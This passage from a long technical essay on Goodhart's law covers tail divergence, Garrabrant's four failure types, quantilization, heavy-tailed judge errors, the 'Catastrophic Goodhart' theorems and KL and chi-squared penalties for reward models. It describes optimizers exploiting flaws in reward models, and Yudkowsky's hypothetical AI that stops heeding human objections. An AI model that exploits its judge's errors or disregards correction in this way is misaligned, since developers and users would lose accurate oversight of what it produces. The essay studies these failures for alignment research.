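|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 32% | 69% | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| Top 1% | 13% | 54% | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 5% | 44% | 1.68 | 3.03 |
| Top one in a million | 0.4% | 26% | 2.47 | 4.45 |

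Both facts follow from the slope of the line that predicts ability from height. When ρ is 0.5, each extra standard deviation of height raises expected ability by only half a standard deviation, but ability would have to rise by a full standard deviation to stay as extreme as height. The average ability of people in the top 1% for height is 1.0 standard deviations below the cutoff for the top 1% in ability. For the tallest one in a million, the gap is 2.3 standard deviations. Among people of the same height, ability has a standard deviation of 0.87, however tall they are, so a smaller share of people can make up the gap as it grows.

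The word "independence" is misleading here. If height and ability were unrelated, someone in the top millionth for height would have a one-in-a-million chance of being in the top millionth for ability. At ρ = 0.5 the chance is more than 4,000 times as high. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* notes, in discussing asset prices, that two normal variables can remain dependent in the tail even when this limit is zero. De Carvalho and Ramos describe a second measure, of how quickly joint extremes become rare, which equals ρ for normal variables. It implies that the chance in the table shrinks roughly in proportion to p raised to the power (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.5 that power is one third, so making the group a thousand times smaller cuts the chance by a factor of about ten.

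*Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* (2026) makes this mistake in a footnote. It claims that, in a large sample of n people, the chance that the person highest on one trait is also highest on the other approaches 1/n, as if the traits were unrelated. For any positive correlation ρ, the chance falls more slowly than 1/n. With a thousand people and ρ = 0.5, it is about 4%, whereas 1/n would give 0.1%.

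The same essay mainly discusses cases where extremes do go together. Arnold Schwarzenegger was a champion bodybuilder, a film star and a state governor, which would be extraordinarily unlikely if these successes were unrelated. But bodybuilding made him famous enough for films, and films made him famous enough for politics. When one success causes the next, or when a single cause with occasional huge values drives several traits, someone at the very top in one may have a good chance of being at the top in another. Without such links, asymptotic independence is hard to remove. *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities* (2009) shows that it holds even after quite severe changes to the shape of the distribution.

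None of this is a reason to choose shorter people. Lewis writes that the option you estimate to be best is probably not the best, but it remains your best bet because you don't know which other option is better. He would bet on someone 6 feet 11 inches tall over someone 6 feet 4. If ρ were 0.5 and a standard deviation of height were 3 inches, he would win that bet about 83% of the time.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

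In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted Goodhart failures into four types and listed the separation of the tails under the regressional type. Manheim and Garrabrant then defined the four types more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. They write that this can't be avoided, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal in the tail.

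Garrabrant nevertheless considered it by far the mildest of the four. He advised choosing the option with the largest proxy value anyway when it is the only problem. That is also the right choice in the normal model, where the winner's expected true value is ρe_n standard deviations above the mean and keeps growing as more options are searched. To forecast the true value accurately, he suggested shrinkage or a second measurement.

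There are exceptions even when the error is pure noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a true value with a standard deviation of 1 and an error that is either +10 or −10 with equal odds. The highest measurement almost always belongs to an option with the +10 error, so picking it ignores about half of the options. With ten options, the pick has an average true value of 1.12. Someone who realizes that a measurement of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2 can find the best option nearly every time and average 1.54. Garrabrant's advice therefore requires that expected true value rise with the measurement. This condition can also fail when errors have heavy tails, a case that *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses.

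The extremal type is more dangerous. It occurs when selection reaches values of the proxy so unusual that its ordinary relationship with the goal no longer holds. Garrabrant's mathematical example starts with two correlated normal variables, U and V, and removes every point outside a large circle around the average. Someone then samples points and keeps the one with the highest U. If ρ is 0.5 and the circle has a radius of 3 standard deviations, the winner's average V is approximately:

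| Points sampled | Without the circle | With the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

A modest search finds points that are high on both U and V. As the search grows, it gets closer to the right-hand edge of the circle, where U is 3 and V can only be zero. The largest searches do hardly better than a random pick. Yet U and V are positively correlated across the whole disc, so someone who checked only the correlation would get no warning.

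One commenter on Garrabrant's taxonomy gave the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record. He was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died at 22. A line fitted to ordinary people's height and basketball ability would predict that he was an extraordinary player. A random 7-foot man, by contrast, would probably be quite good but not good enough for the NBA, which is just regression toward the mean.

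Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type according to why the prediction fails. Sometimes the model was too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a relationship that curves only outside the range of the data. Sometimes a different process takes over, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds beyond those it was built for. Wadlow's case is closer to the second kind, since much of his height came from a disease rather than from the ordinary variation that accompanies athletic ability. It is harder to say at what height the change begins. Another commenter pointed out that the outcome is much less obvious for someone who is 7 feet 1 inch, and there are few people that tall to learn from.

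In the causal type, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a coach who makes the team taller by giving the players high-heeled shoes. In the adversarial type, people with other goals exploit the proxy, like college players who exaggerate their height because they know scouts want tall players.

Demski and Garrabrant think that as optimization increases, the four types tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn that solving one doesn't solve the others. The disc illustrates why, since a chooser who stopped at a hundred points would see only a mild regressional effect.

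### Yudkowsky's more worried reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, combined the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law under the name *Goodhart's Curse*. He argues that a powerful AI that maximizes U will find the places where U exceeds V the most, even without intending to exploit them. The more options it can search, the smaller the flaws in U it can find.

Yudkowsky's example has five actions worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five worth −$20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time. In a discussion of *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a commenter objected that the optimizer's curse disappoints people who optimize but doesn't leave them worse off than people who don't. That is true when all the estimates are equally reliable, but in Yudkowsky's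 example picking the highest estimate yields about −$17 on average, while picking at random yields −$5.

Shrinking the estimates would avoid the bad actions, as it did with the speculative charities. Yudkowsky replies that shrinkage relies on a prior and on estimates of how large the errors are, and a wide enough search will find the places where these are wrong. He extends this to an AI that is cautious because it is uncertain about human values. Suppose its designers mistakenly define human values as whatever human brains want most, and the AI never doubts the definition itself. While it knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence about what they want. Once it has scanned a brain and concluded that giving everyone heroin best satisfies the definition, objections give it no new evidence, and it stops being cautious.

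Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has worked out the exact conditions for this curse. He notes that if U and V are correlated normal variables, picking the highest U is the best strategy and will probably obtain a very high V. His disagreement with Garrabrant is therefore mostly about which model describes a powerful AI. In the normal model, errors are equally large everywhere, so searching further never leads to a region where they are worse. Yudkowsky expects some parts of the space that the designers never examined to contain large flaws. He gives good reason to expect that a large search will find such flaws if they exist, but he doesn't estimate how common they are.

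### Does Bayesian correction solve the problem?

Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian estimates avoid the regressional type of Goodhart's law, since choosing by posterior mean leads to no disappointment on average. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The guarantee holds only if the prior is right, or at least if one of the hypotheses the reasoner considers is true, an assumption known as realizability. Demski thinks realizability is unrealistic for any reasoner that is a small part of a much more complicated world.

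The assumption fails if, for example, the true correlation between height and ability is 0.5 but a scout considers only values from 0.7 to 0.9. After thousands of players, Bayesian updating will bring the scout's estimate down to about 0.7 and no lower. The scout will still expect people 4 standard deviations above average in height to average 2.8 standard deviations above average in ability, when they actually average 2.

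Demski suggests requiring calibration instead, which means that nobody could improve the estimates by raising or lowering all those of a given size. A scout who compared past predictions with results would soon notice the difference between 2.8 and 2 and correct it, whatever the original hypotheses were. This solves much of the regressional problem but not the extremal one, because a scout can't build up a record of people like Wadlow.

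He also doubts the argument of Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that spreading belief over many possible goals makes extreme optimization safe. Averaging several slightly wrong goals produces another slightly wrong goal. Suppose an AI gives 40% weight to the true goal and 60% to a false one. An action that scores −100 on the true goal and +100 on the false one has an expected score of +20, so the AI would take it. Without further assumptions, a true goal with less than half of the weight may have no effect on what the AI chooses.

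Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability, but said he defines human preferences by the procedure that constructs them, so the correct answer must be among the possibilities. He also argued that the 50% threshold applies only if value rises and falls roughly in proportion to resources. If losing something essential is catastrophic, the same action might score −1,000 on the true goal, for an expected score of −340, and the AI would reject it. Demski accepted that some further assumption is needed but was reluctant to make it about resources. He hoped hypotheses learned from the same data would agree enough that it would be hard to satisfy most of them while badly violating one.

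Armstrong's reply works if the designers know which losses would be catastrophic and can represent them in the AI's possible goals. It doesn't protect against a loss nobody thought to include, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky. David Manheim agreed with Demski about the regressional and extremal types but defended using mixtures of proxies for the causal type. If several proxies each have some chance of causing the goal, an action that raises all of them is more likely to work than one that raises only one.

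*AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the AI Safety Camp research program, reaches a conclusion close to Demski's. An agent with ideal beliefs would choose as well as its knowledge allowed, but real agents have to approximate those beliefs, and the actions that look best often lie far from the data, where the prior matters most.

Another response is to search less hard. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, in which a chooser starts from a trusted set of options, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the average error in the trusted set is at most c, the average overestimate of the pick is at most c/f, even if all the error is in the top options. With an average error of 1 point, picking from the top 10% limits the overestimate to 10 points, and picking from the top 1% limits it to 100. In the example with the circle, a random pick from the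 top 1% of points has an average V of about 0.8 however many points there are, while the top-ranked of 10,000 points averages 0.3. But the chooser needs a trusted set and some idea of its average error, and Demski and Garrabrant don't know where either would come from. Lowering f may also improve the results up to a point and then, possibly without warning, make them much worse.

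## A judge that occasionally makes very large errors

In the disc example, a wide search failed because the relationship between the proxy and the goal changed at the edge. A wide search can also fail when that relationship is the same everywhere, if the measurement occasionally contains a very large error. Suppose an AI system writes many research proposals, a human judge scores them, and the highest-scoring one gets funded. V is a proposal's true merit, U its score and X the judge's error. The judge is usually accurate but occasionally misjudges a proposal completely. For now, we assume that these mistakes are unrelated to merit.

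### One proposal in a thousand

In the simplest version, true values have a standard normal distribution. The judge scores 999 of every 1,000 proposals at exactly their true value and adds 100 points to the other one, which is chosen at random.

| Proposals | Chance that at least one gets extra points | True value of the winner, on average | True value of the best available, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
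| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.5 | 4.4 |

With a hundred proposals, usually none has an inflated score, so the best one wins. With a thousand, often exactly one does, and that proposal wins even though it is no better than average. The winner's average quality is lowest, at about 0.9, with roughly 2,500 proposals, and then rises again. Among 10,000 proposals, about ten have inflated scores, and the best of them wins because each gained the same 100 points. But it takes more than 50,000 proposals to get back to the average that a hundred gave.

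The correlation between score and true value in this example is 0.30. If the errors were normal and the correlation were the same, the winner's true value would rise steadily as the search widened, from 0.76 for a hundred proposals to 1.16 for ten thousand. As in the disc example, the correlation alone doesn't show whether a wider search will help.

### Errors of many sizes

The winner's true value recovers only because all the large errors are equal. If they average 100 points but vary with a standard deviation of 10, the winner of 100,000 proposals has an average true value of only about 0.25, because differences in the size of the error affect which proposal wins far more than differences in true value do. Searching more proposals still raises the winner's true value in that case, but very slowly. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a wider search can stop helping altogether.

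One way to see why is to look at the gap between the largest error and the second largest. The table gives its average, in standard deviations of the error:

| Distribution of errors | 10 proposals | 1,000 proposals | 1,000,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, where the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³ | 1.1 | 5.2 | 52 |

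As the number of proposals grows, normal errors leave the luckiest proposals with increasingly similar errors, so differences in merit can decide between them. But if the errors follow a power law, the gap between the luckiest proposal's error and the others grows until no plausible difference in merit could change the result.

Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, shows that heavy tails can arise even when every measurement has a normal error. He imagines someone reading 2,000 medical trials of treatments whose quality has a standard normal distribution. Shrinkage would halve a trial's result if its noise had a standard deviation of 1, and divide it by ten if the standard deviation were 3.

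Now suppose that half of the trials are of each kind and the reader can't tell which. A higher result is then evidence of a better treatment, but also of a noisier trial. A result of 2.5 gives an expected quality of 0.64, while a result of 4.5, which almost certainly came from a noisy trial, gives 0.52. Above 4.5, expected quality rises again, reaching 1.0 for a result of 10, because the noise level is never higher than 3.

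Neyman then removes that limit by letting the logarithm of the noise level follow a bell curve, so that most trials have noise between 1 and 3 but a few have much more. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and keeps falling as results get higher. The reader could not conclude from any result that a treatment is in the top quarter. The commenter Fabien Roger tried other distributions and found that their shapes mattered little apart from their tails. The reader could trust the top results if quality had the fatter tail, but not if noise did.

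### When a higher threshold gains nothing

A proposal's score is the sum of its true value V and its error X. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from 3 and 3 as from 6 and 0. On a graph of X against V, equally likely combinations lie on circles. Because the circles bulge outward, the most likely point on the line X + V = 6 is where X and V are both 3, so very high scores come from proposals that are both good and lucky.

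Suppose instead that both densities fall as e raised to the power −√|x|, so both have heavy tails. A score of 100 is then about 60 times as likely to come from a merit of 100 and an error of 0 as from 50 of each. The contour lines of the joint density bend inward, like the sides of a four-pointed star, and the most likely points on the line X + V = 100 are at its two ends, where either merit or error is 0. A very high score is therefore due almost entirely to merit or almost entirely to error, and if the error has the heavier tail, the cause is nearly always error. Exponential tails are the border between the two patterns, because their contour lines are straight.

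Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a precise version. They model selection as keeping everything that scores at least t, then raise t without limit. Their theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely as a single error to exceed x, in the limit of large x.
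- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ × Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t increases, so proposals that pass an extremely high threshold are on average no better than proposals picked at random.

Under the subexponential condition, when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Power laws and the log-normal distribution satisfy this condition, which is only slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.

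For the proof, compare how likely proposals of different merit are to pass. A proposal worth v passes if its error is at least t − v, so relative to a proposal worth zero its chance of passing is

Q(v) = Pr(X > t − v)/Pr(X > t).

If errors follow the 1/x³ power law and t is 1,000, a proposal worth 3 is only 0.9% more likely to pass than one worth zero. If errors are standard normal and t is 10, the proposal worth 3 is about 170 billion times as likely to pass as the one worth zero. With a heavy tail, Q(v) is close to 1 for all ordinary values of v, so the proposals that pass have nearly the same mix of true values as the whole group.

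The rest of the proof deals with unusual values of v. Very bad proposals are rare, and even rarer among those that pass. Proposals that pass with both a fairly large V and a fairly large X are rare because X is subexponential. The remaining proposals have a true value close to t. There are few of them, but each is worth about t, so the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t.

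Selection can succeed even when most of the winners are mistakes. Suppose the probability that the judge's error X exceeds t falls as 1/t³, and the probability that a proposal's true value V exceeds t falls as 1/t³·⁵. As the threshold t rises, the share of passing proposals that pass on merit falls as 1/√t. But each of these is worth more than t, so their contribution to the average value grows as √t. Someone who funded every passing proposal would mostly fund bad ones, but the average value of the funded proposals would still rise with the threshold.

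### When a higher threshold keeps helping

Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for light-tailed errors. Suppose V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. Then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. The condition on the ratio holds for normal errors and implies a tail lighter than any exponential.

For any number c, the proof compares proposals worth less than c with proposals worth more than c + 1. A proposal in the lower group needs an error of more than t − c to pass, while an error of t − c − 1 is always enough for one in the upper group. As t grows, errors of the larger size become vanishingly rare compared with errors of the smaller size, so the lower group's share of the proposals that pass shrinks toward zero. Those that still pass can't lower the average much, because the better proposals in the lower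 group are more likely to pass. The average value of the proposals that pass therefore ends up above c. Since this is true for every c, the average grows without limit as t grows.

The true values can have a much lighter tail than the errors, as long as the errors meet the condition. A similar argument explains why the winner's true value eventually recovers under the judge who adds 100 points. If no error exceeds 100, a score of t requires a true value of at least t − 100. But both theorems describe only what happens in the limit. With that judge, the winner's true value eventually grows without bound as the number of proposals increases, yet it falls by more than half between a hundred and a few thousand proposals.

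A stronger condition rules out such dips. If the density of the errors is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward, then a higher score never lowers the expected true value. Among proposals that score u, the density at true value v is proportional to f_V(v) × f_X(u − v). Raising the score from u to a higher value w multiplies it by

f_X(w − v)/f_X(u − v).

The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between log f_X at two points a fixed distance apart, and increasing v moves both points to the left. The slope of log f_X never increases from left to right, so moving the points left can't lower the difference. The higher score therefore gives more weight to larger values of v, and the average can't fall. Normal errors are log-concave, but the errors of the judge who adds 100 points aren't, because they cluster around two separate values.

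Exponential errors are also log-concave, but only just, because the logarithm of their density is a straight line. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the score passes 1, raising it further doesn't change the expected true value, because once an exponential error has exceeded some amount, its chance of exceeding it by another point doesn't depend on that amount. If the errors average 0.1, the expected true value is 0.90 for every score above 1.

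### Power-law errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They tell the two apart by the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options, which is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form. For independent errors, they find the strong form when the errors follow a power law and the true values are bounded or have a much thinner tail.

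Suppose again that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the judge always overrates proposals, by at least 0.1. The chance that the error exceeds x is (0.1/x)³. The correlation between score and true value is 0.96, so this looks like an excellent judge. For thresholds of 1.1 and above, the average true value of the proposals that pass works out to t/(2t − 1):

| Minimum score, t | Share of proposals that pass | Average true value |
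|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 |

Taking the top 5% works very well, but being more selective loses most of the benefit. The average moves back toward 0.5, the result of choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute the decline to how far a power-law error tends to overshoot a threshold. In this example, errors above any given size average 1.5 times that size. A perfect proposal needs an error of at least 1 to score at least 2. Such errors average 1.5, so the average score is 2.5. A worthless proposal needs an error of at least 2, and those errors average 3, so its average score is 3. Among proposals that score at least 2, a higher score therefore suggests a worse proposal.

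A chooser who knew the distribution of errors would do best to pick a proposal that scored close to 1.1, rather than the one with the top score. A score of 1.1 is the highest that a perfect proposal can get with the smallest possible error.

### No worse than a random choice

Heavy-tailed errors can make selection useless, but if they are independent of merit, they can't make it worse on average than a random choice. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an essay with early versions of the two limit theorems, gives a short proof. Suppose the error is fixed at some value x. A proposal then passes if its true value V is at least t − x, and the average of V above any cutoff is at least its overall average. This holds for every x, so it also holds when the errors vary.

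The same argument covers a judge who keeps only the top proposal. For any given error and rival scores, a proposal wins if its true value is above some cutoff, so learning that it won should never lower our estimate of its merit.

Because of this result, some readers disliked Kwa and Thomas's name for the return of E[V | U ≥ t] to E[V], "catastrophic Goodhart". One objected that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe. An AI company might take the theorem as reassurance that optimizing a flawed measure does no harm in the worst case.

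The researchers replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the standard term for a neural network losing one skill entirely while it learns another. The network then performs the old skill only as well as an untrained network would. They added that a random choice can still be harmful. If the options are the plans of a very capable AI system, an average plan may be disastrous, so a selection process that does no better than chance has failed.

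The name "winner's curse" fits that last case, but the objection is right that the mathematics doesn't predict an outcome worse than the starting point. However, the reassuring reading assumes that a judge's errors are independent of merit, which is true of few real judges.

### When errors depend on merit

Many readers considered independence the least plausible assumption. Some errors do not behave like random noise added to the truth. A smile usually means that someone is happy, but it would mean nothing in a world filled with lifeless copies of smiling faces. An expert usually judges a research proposal reasonably well, but could give an excellent score to a worthless proposal written to manipulate the reader.

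Kwa and Thomas agreed that independence was a strong assumption that real cases violate. They wanted to find out whether things could go wrong even without a conflict between goals, since others had already shown how optimizing one goal can damage another. They thought that extremal Goodhart failure, in which the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values, mattered more overall. This is a fair defense of the heavy-tail theorem, which shows that independence isn't enough to make selection safe. It doesn't help the light-tail theorem, which guarantees unlimited success only if its assumptions hold.

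Kwa and colleagues give an example of how easily that promise fails. The true value V is standard normal. The judge's error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The judge is therefore unbiased at every true value, its errors always have light tails, and it rates the best and worst proposals with perfect accuracy. Yet E[V | U ≥ t] stays bounded as t increases.

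The limit is 1, not 0 as they claim. For large t, a proposal can score at least t in two ways. It can be worth t, which has a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2), or it can have a true value v between −1 and 1 and an error of at least t − v, which has a probability of roughly e^(−(t − v)²/8). The second is far more likely, so almost every proposal that passes has a true value between −1 and 1.

Within that range, larger values of v have an advantage because they need less luck. Compared with a proposal worth zero, one worth 1 is more likely to pass by a factor of roughly e raised to the power t/4 − 1/8. Proposals worth 1 are somewhat rarer, but by a fixed factor of 0.61, which soon stops mattering. The proposals that pass therefore pile up just below V = 1:

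| Minimum score, t | Average true value of the proposals that pass |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

A true value of 1 is around the 84th percentile, so the selected proposals are good, but extra selection never gets beyond that. If the judge's error variance were 4 for every proposal, a proposal that scored u would be worth u/5 on average, which rises without limit as u does. When the judge is more accurate about outstanding proposals, they no longer have a chance of being overestimated as much as the others, and they need that chance to compete for the highest scores.

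Selection can also do worse than a random choice when the judge's errors depend on the true values. Suppose the judge is exactly right about proposals worth −3 or more, but adds or subtracts 1,000 points, with equal chances, to the score of any worse proposal. Such proposals are rare, about 1 in 740, and the judge's errors on them average zero. But among 10,000 proposals, about seven of these terrible ones will gain 1,000 points. One of them will almost always win, so the winner's true value averages about −3. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes how to extend this example to almost any distribution of true values with no lower limit. If the errors grow fast enough as proposals get worse, raising the threshold selects ever worse proposals.

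In that example, the judge is obviously less reliable about bad proposals. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the difference can be much harder to detect. In their version, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value, so checking the average and spread of the errors at each level of quality would reveal nothing wrong. Only the tail of the error distribution varies, and it is slightly thicker for worse options. As selection becomes more extreme, it favors the options with the thickest tails, and the expected true value of the selected option falls without limit.

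Dependence between the error and the true value is sometimes harmless. In a comment on his own essay, Neyman distinguishes noisy measurements from partial ones, which measure some of an option's effects exactly and leave out the rest. If the missing effects average zero and are independent of the measured ones, then E[V | U = u] = u, so on average the winner is as good as it looked. The error still depends strongly on the true value, because it equals minus the missing effects, which are part of that value.

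### Keeping a language model close to its starting point

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's judgments of the model's answers, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model is the fallible judge here. To limit the damage from its errors, developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from the base model, the version they started with.

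The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model gives an answer with probability P and the base model gives it with probability Q, the KL divergence is the average of log(P/Q) over the new model's answers.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as you like. Suppose the base model has a 1/x³ chance of producing an answer with a reward above x. Then only one answer in a billion has a reward above 1,000, and those answers average 1,500. If a new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, its average reward is about 15 higher and its KL divergence is about 0.15.

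The new model can get the same gain with a smaller KL divergence by using rarer answers. The original model gives answers with a reward above a million once in 10¹⁸ times. If the new model gives them once in 100,000 times, the average reward also rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If true quality has a light tail, it can barely improve with a KL divergence that small, so the huge reward is nearly all error. For normally distributed quality, the gain is at most 0.024 standard deviations.

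The penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The model that best trades reward against KL divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(U/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Since U = V + X, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the average quality of the answers is the same as if the reward model had made no errors. The errors only increase the KL divergence. If quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. If X is heavy-tailed, e^(X/β) has an infinite average, and no best model exists.

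To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two small open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences from an ordinary chat model. Rewards for the chat model's text were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random tokens was ambiguous.

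They also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, while ordinary answers averaged 0.33. But it was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same KL divergence, a developer could pick the best of more than a million ordinary answers.

This is decent evidence that these two models didn't have heavy-tailed errors, and weak evidence about other models. The researchers could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a better search might find worse errors. The tests also measured the total reward rather than the error itself, so the researchers had to infer the tail of the error.

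In further experiments, they deliberately created heavy-tailed errors. They drew the true value V and the error X at random, with X contributing a fifth of the variance of the score, and kept the best of up to 65,536 options. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising. With log-normal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, it rose and then fell. In five of six such combinations, the decline began between a hundred and a thousand options.

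They also trained a small language model on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", while adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. Early on, the model wrote reasonable text that used the word slightly too often. By the end, its answers contained little besides "the", and the reward exceeded a billion.

The researchers point out that capping the reward would have prevented this. But a cap can create errors when real value is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are. A trading system with a capped reward would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

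If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorems don't explain why other experiments found that optimizing reward models too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors are not independent of true quality. An answer may exploit a flaw in the reward model through features that people dislike.

### A guarantee without independence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is one.) They make no assumption about tails or independence, and the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong outside those situations and actions.

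In place of KL divergence, they use the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of P/Q − 1 over what the new policy does. Their theorem says that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ,

where both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy.

The standardized proxy equals ρ times the standardized true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can't shift the average of anything with a standard deviation of 1 by more than √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) to the proxy gain. The rest of the proxy gain is ρ times the true gain.

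KL divergence gives no such guarantee because it grows only with the logarithm of P/Q, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. When the rare high-reward answers went from one in a billion to 1%, the KL divergence was 0.15 but χ² was 100,000. For the answers with a reward above a million, the KL divergence fell to 0.0003 while χ² rose to 100 million.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the original guarantee weak and derive a stronger one:

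true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

It is stronger because it accounts for the part of the policy change that went into raising the proxy, which can't also do hidden harm.

Both guarantees run out quickly as selection increases. Suppose that a developer draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For this procedure, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy is normally distributed and ρ is 0.9, the results in standard deviations are:

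| Answers drawn | χ² | True gain if V and X are normal and independent | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 1.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 49 | 2.26 | −0.61 | −0.60 |

A developer who chooses among five answers can be sure of a substantial improvement, no matter how the judge's errors depend on quality. But with a hundred answers, the chosen ones could be worse than the base model's, even if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with quality. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore needs a base model that is already nearly good enough.

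Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the true goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Cars trained on the proxy alone blocked the ramps onto the highway, so highway traffic moved faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five settings, training on the proxy alone did worse on the true measure than the base policy, while training with the best chi-squared penalty did better.

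For language models, the chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over the usual KL penalty. With a larger reward model standing in for true quality, the base model scored 16.4 and a model trained without any penalty scored 9.2. The best KL penalty gave 16.8 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.9.

The difference was much larger in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Penalizing changes in the doses, as the usual method does, failed to improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses lead to very different blood sugar levels over time. Penalizing changes in the resulting combinations of blood sugar level and dose brought most of the improvement that training on the true goal would have.

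## Choosing among a language model's answers with a learned score

A developer can use a reward model without further training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The score is U, and V is how good people would judge the answer to be if they considered it carefully. Reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so the zero point of their scores is arbitrary, and calculating an overstatement requires first putting U and V on the same scale.

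The method is simple, and raising n takes only more computing time. In the normal model, raising n would always help.

### The OpenAI experiments of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of what happens instead. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each of many pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. A smaller model's score was U, and the gold model's score was V, which the researchers could compute for any answer.

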